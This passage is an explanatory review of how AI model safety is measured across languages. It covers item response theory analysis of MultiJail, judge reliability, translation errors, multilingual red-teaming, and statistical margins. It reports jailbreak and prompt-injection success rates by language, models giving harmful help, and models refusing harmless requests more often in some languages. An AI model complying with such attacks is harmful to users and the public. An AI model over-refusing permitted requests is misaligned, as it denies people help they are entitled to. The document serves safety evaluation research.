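An unsafe-response rate doesn't show why a model failed. The model may have weak safeguards in every language, the language may make every request harder to handle, or one particular request may have become harder in translation. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question from the same set of answers. Here each configuration is a student, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of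 a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's robustness, meaning how reliably it gives safe answers in general
- δ, the model's own adjustment in a language, which is negative if the model has a deficit there
- β, the difficulty of the request in English
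- γ, the difficulty that the language adds to every request for every model
- τ, the prompt-specific gap, or the extra difficulty of this request in this language
- α, the request's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

In an invented example, a request has a discrimination of 1 and an English difficulty of −1, and the model has a robustness of 1. In English the bracket is 1 − (−1) = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the model answers safely 88% of the time. If Javanese adds a language difficulty of 0.1 and a prompt-specific gap of 0.9, and the model has no deficit of its own, the bracket falls to 1 and the probability of a safe answer falls to 0.73. Unsafe answers more than double, from 12% to 27%, and the prompt-specific gap accounts for nine tenths of the added difficulty.

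The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ. For example, raising the difficulty of Javanese by 0.5 and lowering every Javanese prompt-specific gap by 0.5 would leave every prediction unchanged. The researchers therefore chose as anchors the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their gaps close to zero. For the other 275, they used a statistical assumption that keeps a gap near zero unless the answers are strong evidence against it. They devised the rule for choosing anchors themselves and did not try other numbers of anchors.

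A single value for robustness makes sense only if a model that refuses one kind of harmful request tends to refuse the others. That held well on MultiJail, where the strongest common factor in the answers was 7.4 times as large as the next one, above the minimum of 3 that the researchers had set. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues apply the same family of methods to eight safety benchmarks. They argue that aggregate scores are hard to interpret because benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily.

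### Models that were least safe in English

The configurations that did worst in English came from three of the five developers.

| Family | Configurations | Unsafe rate over all ten languages (%) | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2 to 6.6 | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3 to 4.4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5 to 11.8 | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3 to 28.1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9 to 3.0 | 4 |

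The pattern is clearest in xAI's Grok. Its unsafe rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali, the lowest of the ten languages. In 2023, Bengali had the highest rate on these requests for both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The difference between English and Bengali was largest in the Grok configurations that answer without a reasoning step, where the unsafe rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

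Grok was still unsafe in Bengali, where its rate was higher than the all-language rate of any configuration from the other four developers. The versions without reasoning had an average robustness of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all configurations, so their safeguards were weak in every language and weakest in English.

GPT models behaved more as the resource explanation predicts, often with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

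A model can also look safe because it doesn't understand the request, as Aya 101 did in Yoruba. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, such as a request for a translation or a reply in an unrelated language. It flagged 4.0% of the Javanese answers, 1.8% of the Swahili ones and 0.7% of the Bengali ones. It also flagged 0.6% of the English answers, though most of those flags are presumably mistakes.

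Leaving out the flagged answers and those that xAI's service had blocked changed every rate by less than one point. English was still 6 to 10 points less safe than the three low-resource languages. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from configurations that did worst in English, and found models complying in detail in English where they gave a short refusal in a low-resource language.

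The check can't rule out shallow understanding. It counts any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model that refused only because of one alarming Bengali word would pass. The study has no set of harmless requests that would reveal this. Claude Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests more often in Arabic and Hindi than in English, and Grok may do something similar in Bengali.

### The same test on XSafety

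Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 3,080 prompts from XSafety, with one answer per prompt instead of ten. They dropped eight Gemini configurations because of service errors. Of the remaining 53, 22 were again least safe in English. In 2023, all four models in the original XSafety study were safest in English.

But they weren't the same 22 configurations. On XSafety, eight Grok configurations no longer did worst in English, and eight GPT configurations now did. So the reversal isn't limited to MultiJail or Grok, but which models show it depends on the test. XSafety also has no Javanese or Swahili, the languages in which GPT models had often done worst on MultiJail. That alone could make English a GPT model's least safe language on XSafety.

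### How strong is the evidence for a reversal?

The 22 configurations amount to far fewer than 22 independent cases, because some are the same model run at different temperatures, which barely changes its safety. Estimated robustness differed by an average of 0.044 between settings of the same model, but by 0.465 between models from different developers, even among those with similar unsafe rates. When the researchers kept only one setting per model, 6 of 16 models did worst in English, almost the same proportion as among all 22 configurations.

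Four of those six models are two releases of a fast version of Grok 4, each counted once with reasoning and once without. The large reversal on MultiJail therefore comes from a single company, whose training choices may be unusual.

DeepSeek's result, with English ranked last in all four configurations, is weaker evidence than it appears. At an unsafe rate of about 3%, one configuration gives roughly 95 unsafe answers to its 3,150 prompts in a language. Each request accounts for ten of those prompts, so the 95 unsafe answers may come from only 10 or 20 requests, and one or two requests could decide which language ranks last. If DeepSeek were equally safe in all ten languages, English would still rank last by chance one time in ten. The four configurations use the same model, so their results would probably be similar.

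Averaged over all configurations, English was also the least safe language. Much of this is due to Grok, which makes up 16 of the 61 configurations. Its poor English results alone put English about 1.7 to 2.5 points behind the three low-resource languages in the overall average. Most configurations from other developers had total unsafe rates in the single digits, so a shift of that size can easily change the ranking. A study with four Grok configurations and 24 GPT ones might have found Swahili or Javanese least safe.

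Most of the models are also among their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, such as GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers used only models they could reach through commercial services, so the results don't cover Llama, Qwen and the other open models used in most of the work on refusal directions.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on matched prompts in several languages. Both got worse at mathematics in lower-resource languages, by up to 20 and 15 percentage points respectively. Their refusals followed contrasting patterns, so refusal depended on the model as well as the language.

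Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may be least safe in English because people wrote the MultiJail requests in English to get past safeguards, and the requests may be less effective in translation. But that should affect every model, and GPT models weren't least safe in English on the same requests. The researchers also suggest that developers balance helpfulness and safety differently.

These two ideas could work together. Suppose a developer uses mostly English examples to train a model to be unusually willing to answer. If refusals learned in English carry over imperfectly to Bengali, that willingness may carry over imperfectly too, and the model would refuse more in Bengali. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would require access to Grok's internals or training data.

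### Javanese, Swahili and Mandarin

A language's resources may still matter despite the finding about English. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the 275 non-anchor requests had an added gap in each language, meaning that the request became unusually hard in translation, with a τ larger than the size of γ, the language's general effect. Javanese and Swahili, both low-resource languages, had the largest shares, at 44% and 34%. The other seven languages had between 17% and 27%.

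This is compatible with Grok's lower unsafe rates in both languages. The prompt-specific gap τ is the same for every model, but δ varies by model. Grok's δ was mostly positive outside English, which offset the added difficulty.

The average size of the gaps, ignoring whether they made a request harder or easier, follows a language's resources less closely. The table also shows how well three model judges agreed in each language, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement).

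| Language | Average size of prompt-specific gap | Agreement among three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Korean | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Vietnamese | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Bengali | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Arabic | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Swahili | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Thai | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Mandarin | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| English | 0 by definition | 0.78 |

Mandarin has the smallest gaps of the nine languages, followed closely by Italian. In the invented example, a gap of Mandarin's average size that made the request harder would lower the chance of a safe answer from 88% to 81%, while one of Javanese's average size would lower it to 75%. Requests translated into Mandarin therefore have much the same effect as in English, which fits the small differences in Anthropic's tests. But the average gap measures how evenly translation affects the requests, not how often models respond unsafely,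 so a model with a general deficit in Mandarin could still be less safe in that language.

Using English as the reference language could in principle have produced the reversal. When the researchers used Mandarin instead, 21 configurations were least safe in English, down from 22.

Korean fits the resource explanation poorly, since it has far more text online than Swahili but larger gaps. Across all nine languages, language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. The rest depended on the specific combination of request and language.

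The researchers also ran prediction tests, which support the same conclusion. They hid a random fifth of the results and measured how well different kinds of information could separate safe answers from unsafe ones, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Language only | 0.53 |
| Model only | 0.70 |
| Model and language | 0.71 |
| Request and language | 0.89 |
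| Full formula | 0.94 |

The language of a request was almost useless for predicting whether the answer would be safe. Which model answered was a much better predictor, and adding the language improved the AUC by only 0.01. This is partly because models differ in which languages they handle worst, so the effects cancel out when averaged across models. Even with a modest AUC, a difference between languages can matter to users. If a model's unsafe rate were 2% in English and 4% in Swahili, Swahili speakers would face twice the risk, but knowing the language would still do little to predict whether any one answer was safe.

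Some of the prompt-specific gaps may come from the formula, which gives each request one discrimination value for all ten languages. Tests of ability provide evidence against using a single value. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted similar formulas separately in each language to the answers of about 100 open models on translated mathematics and general knowledge questions. Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in the others, but their discrimination values hardly matched between languages.

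Suppose a request has a discrimination of 2 in English and 1 in Swahili, and a model's robustness exceeds the request's difficulty by 1 in both. The chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%, in English and σ(1), or 73%, in Swahili. A formula that assumes a discrimination of 2 in both languages can match the Swahili figure only by adding a gap of 0.5, which makes the request seem harder in Swahili even though its difficulty is the same.

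Dhar and colleagues also found that 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the knowledge questions became significantly harder or easier relative to English, after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. Swahili had the highest share on both tests, with 69% on knowledge and 63% on mathematics, where it tied with Telugu. Neither test measures refusal, so some of what looks like a safety gap on individual requests may be an ordinary effect of translating any test. This effect seems to be stronger in Swahili than in Spanish or German.

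### Flaws in the translations

Native speakers translated MultiJail, but the translations contain a surprising number of errors. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Mandarin, Thai and Bengali rate all 315 translations in their own language, 945 in total. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, which together make up 11% of the translations.

Some translation errors removed the harmful meaning. In one Bengali translation, a slang term for stealing a car became a phrase about warming the car up. The judge counted 57% of the models' answers to this mostly innocent question as unsafe, so the mistranslation made the models look less safe than they were.

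Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in prompt-specific gaps (the correlation between quality and gap size was about −0.10). Translations with the two lowest ratings had a much larger average gap than good ones, 0.58 compared with 0.13, but they explained little of the overall variance because they made up only 4% of the total.

The 1% figure is probably too low. It relies on automatic quality scores, which agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings (a correlation of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Mandarin), and noise in the scores makes quality seem to explain less than it does. The native speakers' ratings had almost no correlation with the gaps, which supports the low estimate. But nobody rated the Javanese or Swahili translations by hand, and those languages have the most added gaps.

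*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures what a model loses through safety training in different languages, also concludes that translation can't explain the differences it found. Automatic quality scores for its six languages fell within a narrow range, and Chinese scored lowest. Such scores are only as reliable as the program that produces them. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, a model rated 99.6% of the translations it checked as faithful. MultiJail's native speakers rated different translations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to have people check at least a sample of the translations.

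A single bad item can also distort a conclusion about types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft have the highest average, at 4.02. One request about car theft accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft entries, including the five largest gaps in the study. Without those eight, the theft average drops to about 2.1, below the averages for discrimination and bullying. Mistranslation may not be the only cause, since that request's gaps were large even in Italian and Korean, but one request is a poor basis for a claim about theft.

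Even an accurate translation can be a poor match for the English request. The native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated requests with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these referred to American institutions, and others sounded less threatening or more formal in the speaker's culture than in English. The other 18 involved ideas that people understand almost everywhere, and their gaps remain unexplained.

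### How far to trust a model judge

Two of the study's authors graded 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe 93.2% and 96.6% of the time. They graded only about 30 answers per language. In Mandarin, one evaluator's kappa with GPT-5.2 was 0.56 and the other's was 0.90. In Swahili, both had a kappa of 1.0, but they read those answers through Google Translate, which can hide details on which people might disagree.

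Replacing the judge changed the unsafe rates. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same answers, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, and the least safe Grok configuration's rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. The increase for GPT-4o mini was larger than the difference between the safest and least safe GPT configurations. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, rates changed by about one point, some up and some down. The three models compared ranked in the same order under every judge.

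A judge can create a gap between languages only if it is stricter in some than in others. The three judges agreed least in Javanese, and they disagreed on 17.7% of answers among the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. Judge error may therefore have inflated some of the largest gaps, but it is much less likely to explain Grok's difference of 6 to 10 points, whose direction the human readers confirmed.

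Other studies give more reason for caution in low-resource languages. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared scores for models' original answers with scores for the same answers translated into English. The scores were close in high- and mid-resource languages but differed somewhat in Zulu, possibly because translation lost information. *Who Pays More for Safety?* ran a similar comparison. Its overall results hardly changed, although scores for individual answers matched only moderately well.

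A model that knows a language well can still be a poor judge of safety in it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared judges in four languages and found that the best judge in one language wasn't necessarily the best in another. Tiny-Aya, a small multilingual model, scored highest of the judges on a Korean knowledge exam but was the worst at judging safety in Korean.

Researchers often don't measure a judge's reliability in the languages where it is most doubtful. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study involving Arabic whose method had been validated only in English. It also describes a study in which a judge ranked the same answers five times in shuffled order, and only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers kept their rank all five times. Sorting answers into safe and unsafe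 is easier than ranking them, so a safety judge is probably more consistent. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) measures the problem directly by reporting how often human annotators disagreed with the judge in a ten-language test.

### One answer or ten

Most earlier studies took one answer per request. If a model gives harmful help on a request 30% of the time, it will usually refuse in such a test, and the request will look safe. Ten answers would include at least one harmful answer about 97% of the time, because the chance of ten safe answers in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

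Taking one answer per request doesn't bias the average, because lucky refusals and unlucky failures roughly balance over hundreds of requests. The rates from 2023 are therefore still usable. But a single answer can't show which requests are borderline. In a simulation with one known underlying factor, Zhang and colleagues found that the main pattern in the data captured only 24% of the variation with one answer per request, 73% with ten and more than 85% with 30. Because the data were simulated, these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it in real models.

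With ten real answers per request, the estimates were quite stable. Estimates of the prompt-specific gaps from separate sets of answers correlated at about 0.89, and estimates of robustness at 0.99. But repetition removes only random error, so it would not correct a mistranslated request or a judge that consistently misreads Javanese.

Repeated answers also showed that Javanese, Bengali and Swahili had the most borderline requests, which a model sometimes answers safely and sometimes unsafely, while English had the fewest. An average unsafe rate hides this difference. For example, a model could have an unsafe rate of 10% in both English and Javanese, but always fail on the same tenth of requests in English and have a 10% chance of failing on each request in Javanese. After ten attempts at each request, a person would have harmful answers to 10% of the requests in English and about 65% in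 Javanese.

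## What this means for red-teaming in many languages

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully, so that its developer can find weak safeguards before users do. Few developers report doing it in several languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, by Yong and colleagues, examined 24 models that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and had a published technical report. Twenty of them supported many languages, but only five had reports that described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

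### Which languages get tested

Yong and colleagues also surveyed academic research. They collected nearly 300 papers from the main language processing conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 that had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, then dropped the 28% that were about something else. Researchers had studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese, which came second. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

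The survey describes this gap as widening, and English-only papers did outnumber the rest by 83 in 2024, up from 5 in 2020. But their share of all papers has hardly changed. Papers that covered other languages made up 19% of the total from 2020 to 2022, 24% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. The survey also leaves out machine-learning conferences, including the one that published MultiJail.

Developers tend to test the languages they trained the model on. Yong and colleagues point out that Meta's report on Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. They add that others have since adapted the model to languages outside that list, such as Indonesian. A model can also pick up a language from stray text in its pretraining data. People will use the model in that language whether or not the developer supports it, so a list of supported languages is a poor guide to which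 ones need testing.

### Averages and worst cases

Developers that test many languages often report the average score. Yong and colleagues propose adding a worst-case score, which is the score in the model's weakest language. They illustrate it with harmlessness scores from XSafety, where higher is safer.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Weakest language | Languages with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
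| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali | 10 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese | 10 |
| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi | 8 |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali | 10 |

Someone who saw only Vicuna's average of 69.3 would not know that it scored 18.4 in Bengali. The choice of safest model also depends on whether models are compared by their average or their lowest score. ChatGPT has the highest average, but PaLM-2's lowest score is better than ChatGPT's.

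A worst-case score means little without a list of the languages tested, because a developer can improve it by leaving out a difficult language. Llama-2's worst-case score is better than ChatGPT's only because Llama-2 has no score in Bengali, ChatGPT's weakest language. In the eight languages for which both models have scores, ChatGPT's lowest is 79.0.

Vicuna's 18.4 is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the XSafety judge probably counted many nonsensical answers as unsafe. The score correctly indicated a problem in Bengali, but someone had to read the answers to find out that the problem was mostly the model not understanding the prompts.

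### A joint test by government institutes

Governments have begun to work together to test models in many languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes an exercise, led by Singapore, that ran up to February 2025. AI safety institutes and similar public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the models people use in late 2026, but the lessons about method still apply.

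The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another 48 came from a Japanese dataset on private and sensitive information. The remaining 251 tested prompt injection, in which a prompt contains conflicting instructions and the model should follow the safer ones. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Some languages got only part of the set, such as Cantonese, which had 148 prompts, none of which tested prompt injection.

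Human graders marked every answer as acceptable or not, and their verdict overrode the model judge's. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes don't reveal which model is which. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English results. The table shows what each institute found for its own language and the share of answers on which the model judge and the human graders disagreed.

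| Language | Compared with English | Judge and people disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Prompt injection succeeded 63.7% of the time against 26.3% on one model, and 33% against 23% on the other | 18.9 |
| Telugu | Inconsistent, with many irrelevant answers | 15.0 |
| Mandarin | Somewhat less safe on both models | 10.6 |
| Farsi | Only the English answer was acceptable in 21 of 496 cases | 8.9 |
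| French | About 1 point apart on average | 8.3 |
| Korean | More vulnerable to prompt injection | 6.7 |
| Malay | Generally less safe | 5 or less |
| Swahili | More hallucination, and the two models up to 31 points apart | 5 or less |
| Cantonese | No clear difference | 5 or less |

An average score for a language can hide opposite results. In French, both models did 6 to 8 points better than in English on private information, but 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection. Privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in several other languages. Prompt injection was the weakest area overall, especially outside English, so a test that contains only plain requests is likely to miss much of the gap.

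### What the judge missed in Japanese

The Japanese team published the full counts for the 400 MLCommons prompts, which show what a disagreement rate can conceal.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people found unacceptable | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Of those, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Agreement on what was acceptable | 90% | 95% |

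The judge agreed with people on at least 90% of the answers, yet it missed about half of the first model's failures and nearly two thirds of the second's. When most answers are safe, a judge that passes everything will usually be right. The share of real failures that the judge catches is therefore a more useful measure for a safety test than its overall agreement with people.

Whenever the judge was wrong about acceptability, it had passed an answer that people found unacceptable. A developer can correct for this with little work by having a person reread a random sample of the passed answers. The judge passed 359 of the first model's answers, and 40 of them (11%) were unacceptable, so a person rereading 100 would find about 11 failures. Adding 11% of all the passed answers to those the judge flagged gives an estimate close to the true failure rate of 20%.

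Red-teamers have to correct measured failure rates for the judge's errors separately in each language. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both English and Japanese, and the judge catches 80% of the failures in English but 50% in Japanese. The measured rates are then 8% and 5%, and the model looks safer in Japanese.

According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the judge most often went wrong when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In Farsi, its verdict also seemed to depend on a character's name. It rejected a story about a character with an Afghan name who defended his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, in which the hero had a Western name.

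The human grades have limits too. Graders could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have biased their verdicts towards the judge's. Several languages had only one grader. In Korea, four people reviewed the answers and often disagreed, and sometimes the same person changed their mind on a second reading.

### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Most tests outside English use translations to keep the request the same, so any difference in the results should come from the language if the translation is accurate. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, checked random samples of harmful prompts translated by a language model and found errors in 71% of the Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones. They then had models assess and revise the translations against a list of requirements, such as keeping the harmful intent, before people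 corrected the results. This cut the error rates to 12% and 3%.

An accurate translation can still change what a prompt tests. In the institutes' exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used an ordinary word for copying, which sounds much more innocent. The Cantonese grader, who worked in Canada, found that a prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem no longer tested anything, because Eliot's copyright has expired in Canada.

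Writers can instead adapt the prompt to the speakers' setting, or collect prompts that speakers wrote themselves. LinguaSafe mixes all three kinds in 45,000 items across 12 languages. Its native material comes from forums and social media, so it should include insults and local disputes that a translated English set would lack. But Ning and colleagues kept only text that two automated safety classifiers had marked as harmful, so they probably excluded slang that the classifiers didn't recognise.

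Native material also makes languages harder to compare. On LinguaSafe's vulnerability score, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 16.2 in Czech and 30.5 in Hungarian. The model may be less safe in Hungarian, or the Hungarian items may be harder. LinguaSafe reports that most models did significantly better in English than in other languages, but English had the best score for only four of the nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it also rejected more harmless requests in those two languages.

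### Separating language from setting

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of translation and adaptation separately. The team, from the American data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, wrote or adapted 1,235 harmful tasks on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Native Korean speakers helped produce four versions of each of the 670 tasks that refer to particular institutions, people or places.

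| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original | Adapted only |
| Korean | Translated only | Translated and adapted |

A panel of three model judges answered up to seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it gave a workable method. Each question had a weight of 1, 2 or 3 for the severity of the harm:

risk score = 100 × (weights of the questions answered "yes") ÷ (weights of all the questions)

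If the questions have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and the judges answer "yes" to the first two, the score is 100 × 3 ÷ 6 = 50. A safe refusal scores 0.

Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the risk score by an average of about 10 points, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. The researchers had expected Korean settings to raise the score by getting past safeguards built around American ones. On the tasks without local references, 12 of the 14 models were safer in Korean.

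The way the prompts were made partly explains the difference between English and Korean. Red-teamers had refined them in English by testing them repeatedly on leading American models, and their effect depended on details of wording and tone that translation can spoil. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak techniques, leaving one or two plain sentences. The average difference then shrank from about 10 points to 0.9.

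That small average combines opposite results. Five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complied with plain requests 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English. Five open models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, complied 6.0 points more often, which is the familiar safety gap. These open models had looked safer in Korean only because the elaborate English attacks worked less well in Korean.

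This supports one explanation for why many models did worst in English on MultiJail, whose requests also began as English attacks. That explanation doesn't cover every case, because the closed models stayed more cautious in Korean even when the requests were plain. Some of that caution was indiscriminate, since models also refused the harmless counterparts of these tasks more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often.

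Cultural adaptation can also make a test harder to pass. Lee and colleagues cite another Korean benchmark, CAGE, in which adapted prompts got harmful answers more often than direct translations did. CAGE covers a broader range of harms and uses model-generated prompts, so both results may be right. Developers can't assume in advance whether adaptation will make a test easier or harder, and a fair test of jailbreaks in Korean needs red-teamers who develop their attacks in Korean from the start.

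Choosing judges was also difficult. The panel that best matched human graders on the English originals had an F1 score of 0.88 on those and 0.75 on the fully adapted Korean version. F1 combines how many failures a judge catches with how many of the failures it flags are real, and a perfect score is 1. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge, but it declined to grade almost a quarter of the items.

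### A test written in Albanian

Prompts written directly in another language can reveal harms that nobody thought of in English. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 such prompts in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers and no close relatives. The prompts are short, averaging under nine tokens, and imitate what a person might type to a chatbot. Some are written as if by a young or vulnerable user, and others as if by someone with bad intentions.

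Self-harm is the largest of the 11 categories, with 395 prompts. Others cover pressure at school and abuse within families. A flat refusal would often be a bad answer to such prompts, because the person may need support or a referral. Graders therefore can't count every refusal as a success.

Zaghouani and colleagues used formal Standard Albanian, so their test set leaves out most dialect and slang, where they expect much local harmful language to occur. The set also can't be used as it stands to measure a safety gap between Albanian and English. Google Translate produced the English versions and nobody systematically corrected them, so they aren't a reliable basis for comparison.

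Correcting those translations would let researchers compare a test set translated from English with one translated from Albanian, to see how much of a measured gap comes from the direction of translation. Almost every matched test so far starts in English. If translation makes requests less effective, those tests make other languages look safer than they are, and a set that starts in Albanian would make English look safer than it is.

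Translated prompts are best for measuring the gap, adapted ones for testing whether a local setting changes it, and native ones for finding failures that the other two would miss. A developer that can start with only one kind should probably choose carefully checked translations of plain requests, then add native prompts where the model is weak.

### How many prompts are enough?

Even perfect prompts leave some uncertainty, because a test is only a sample of what people might ask. If a model gives harmful help on a share p of n prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is:

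margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 3% on MultiJail's 315 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 315), or 1.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 5%.

The margin-of-error formula fails when a model gives no harmful answers in a test, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1%, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 10,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

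| Prompts in a language | Margin for a 3% rate (points) | Highest plausible rate after no failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Comparing two languages takes more prompts than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose a model's true rates are 3% in English and 5% in Swahili. With 315 separate prompts in each language, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so a test could easily miss the gap. About 1,500 prompts per language would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

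Using the same requests in both languages lets a researcher look only at the requests on which the results differ. The Korean team in the institutes' exercise did this for prompt injection. The attack succeeded in just one language in 127 cases, 98 of them in Korean. If the models were equally vulnerable in both languages, the split would be about 64 to 63, give or take 11. A split of 98 to 29 is very unlikely to be chance, even allowing for some overlap between cases because the same prompts went to two models.

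Testing many languages also makes worst-case scores harder to interpret, because the highest measured rate tends to rise by chance as languages are added. If a model has a true rate of exactly 3% in each of ten languages and a developer tests each with 315 prompts, the highest measured rate will be about 4.5% on average. With 50 languages, it will average above 5%. The developer should retest the worst-scoring language on new prompts before concluding that it really is the weakest.

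These margins cover only sampling error. They don't include errors from a bad translation or a lenient judge, and they apply to real use only if the prompts resemble what people really send. A thousand prompts made by rewording fifty requests also provide much less information than a thousand different requests. When a judge misses half the failures, as it did in Japanese, a larger test narrows the margin without correcting that error.

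### Dividing a limited budget

A developer can't test every language thoroughly, so it has to decide whether to prioritize languages with many users or those with weak results. Suppose 10 million people use a model in Hindi, where its unsafe-response rate is 2%, and 200,000 use it in Hausa, where the rate is 20%. If each person sends one harmful request a year, the model gives 200,000 harmful answers in Hindi and 40,000 in Hausa. Halving the Hindi rate would prevent more harmful answers than reducing the Hausa rate to zero.

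That is a good argument for testing widely used languages closely, but a Hausa speaker who sends such a request is still ten times as likely to get a harmful answer, however few other users there are. Anyone with a translation program can also take advantage of the weak safeguard in Hausa. Counting current users can be misleading too, since a model may have few Hausa users because it works badly in Hausa.

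One reasonable compromise is to test every language briefly, then use the remaining budget where a closer look is most useful. With a budget of 15,000 graded answers, an even split across 30 languages gives 500 prompts per language, with a margin of error of 1.5 points on a 3% rate. Five hundred prompts are more than a developer needs to notice a rate of 20%, but too few to detect a gap of two points.

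The developer could instead use 300 prompts in each language, which takes 9,000 answers. This would measure a true rate of 20% to within about 4.5 points, so a serious weakness would be obvious. Another 3,600 answers would bring the three most widely used languages up to 1,500 prompts each. The last 2,400 would cover 600 new prompts, written by native speakers, in each of the four weakest languages.

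People are often a bigger expense than prompts. Every language needs people to check the translations and read a sample of the answers, and they may be hard to find. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommends several graders per language who check one another's work, but even nine public bodies working together often managed only one. A developer with too few graders might test one or two languages from each group of closely related languages. Refusals learned in Czech carried over well to Slovak, so a developer learns less from testing both than from testing Czech and Hausa. But this is only a way to set priorities, because models differ in which language families they handle badly.

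Developers still have to decide how a model should behave in languages that nobody can test. The Canadian team thought that in most of the Telugu tests the safest reply would have been that the model didn't understand the language, but the models hardly ever gave that reply. However, a model that declined to respond in any untested language would be useless to many people who now get some benefit from it. A warning would harm these users less, and Yong and colleagues propose one for any language in which the developer has done no safety training.

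### What "tested in N languages" should disclose

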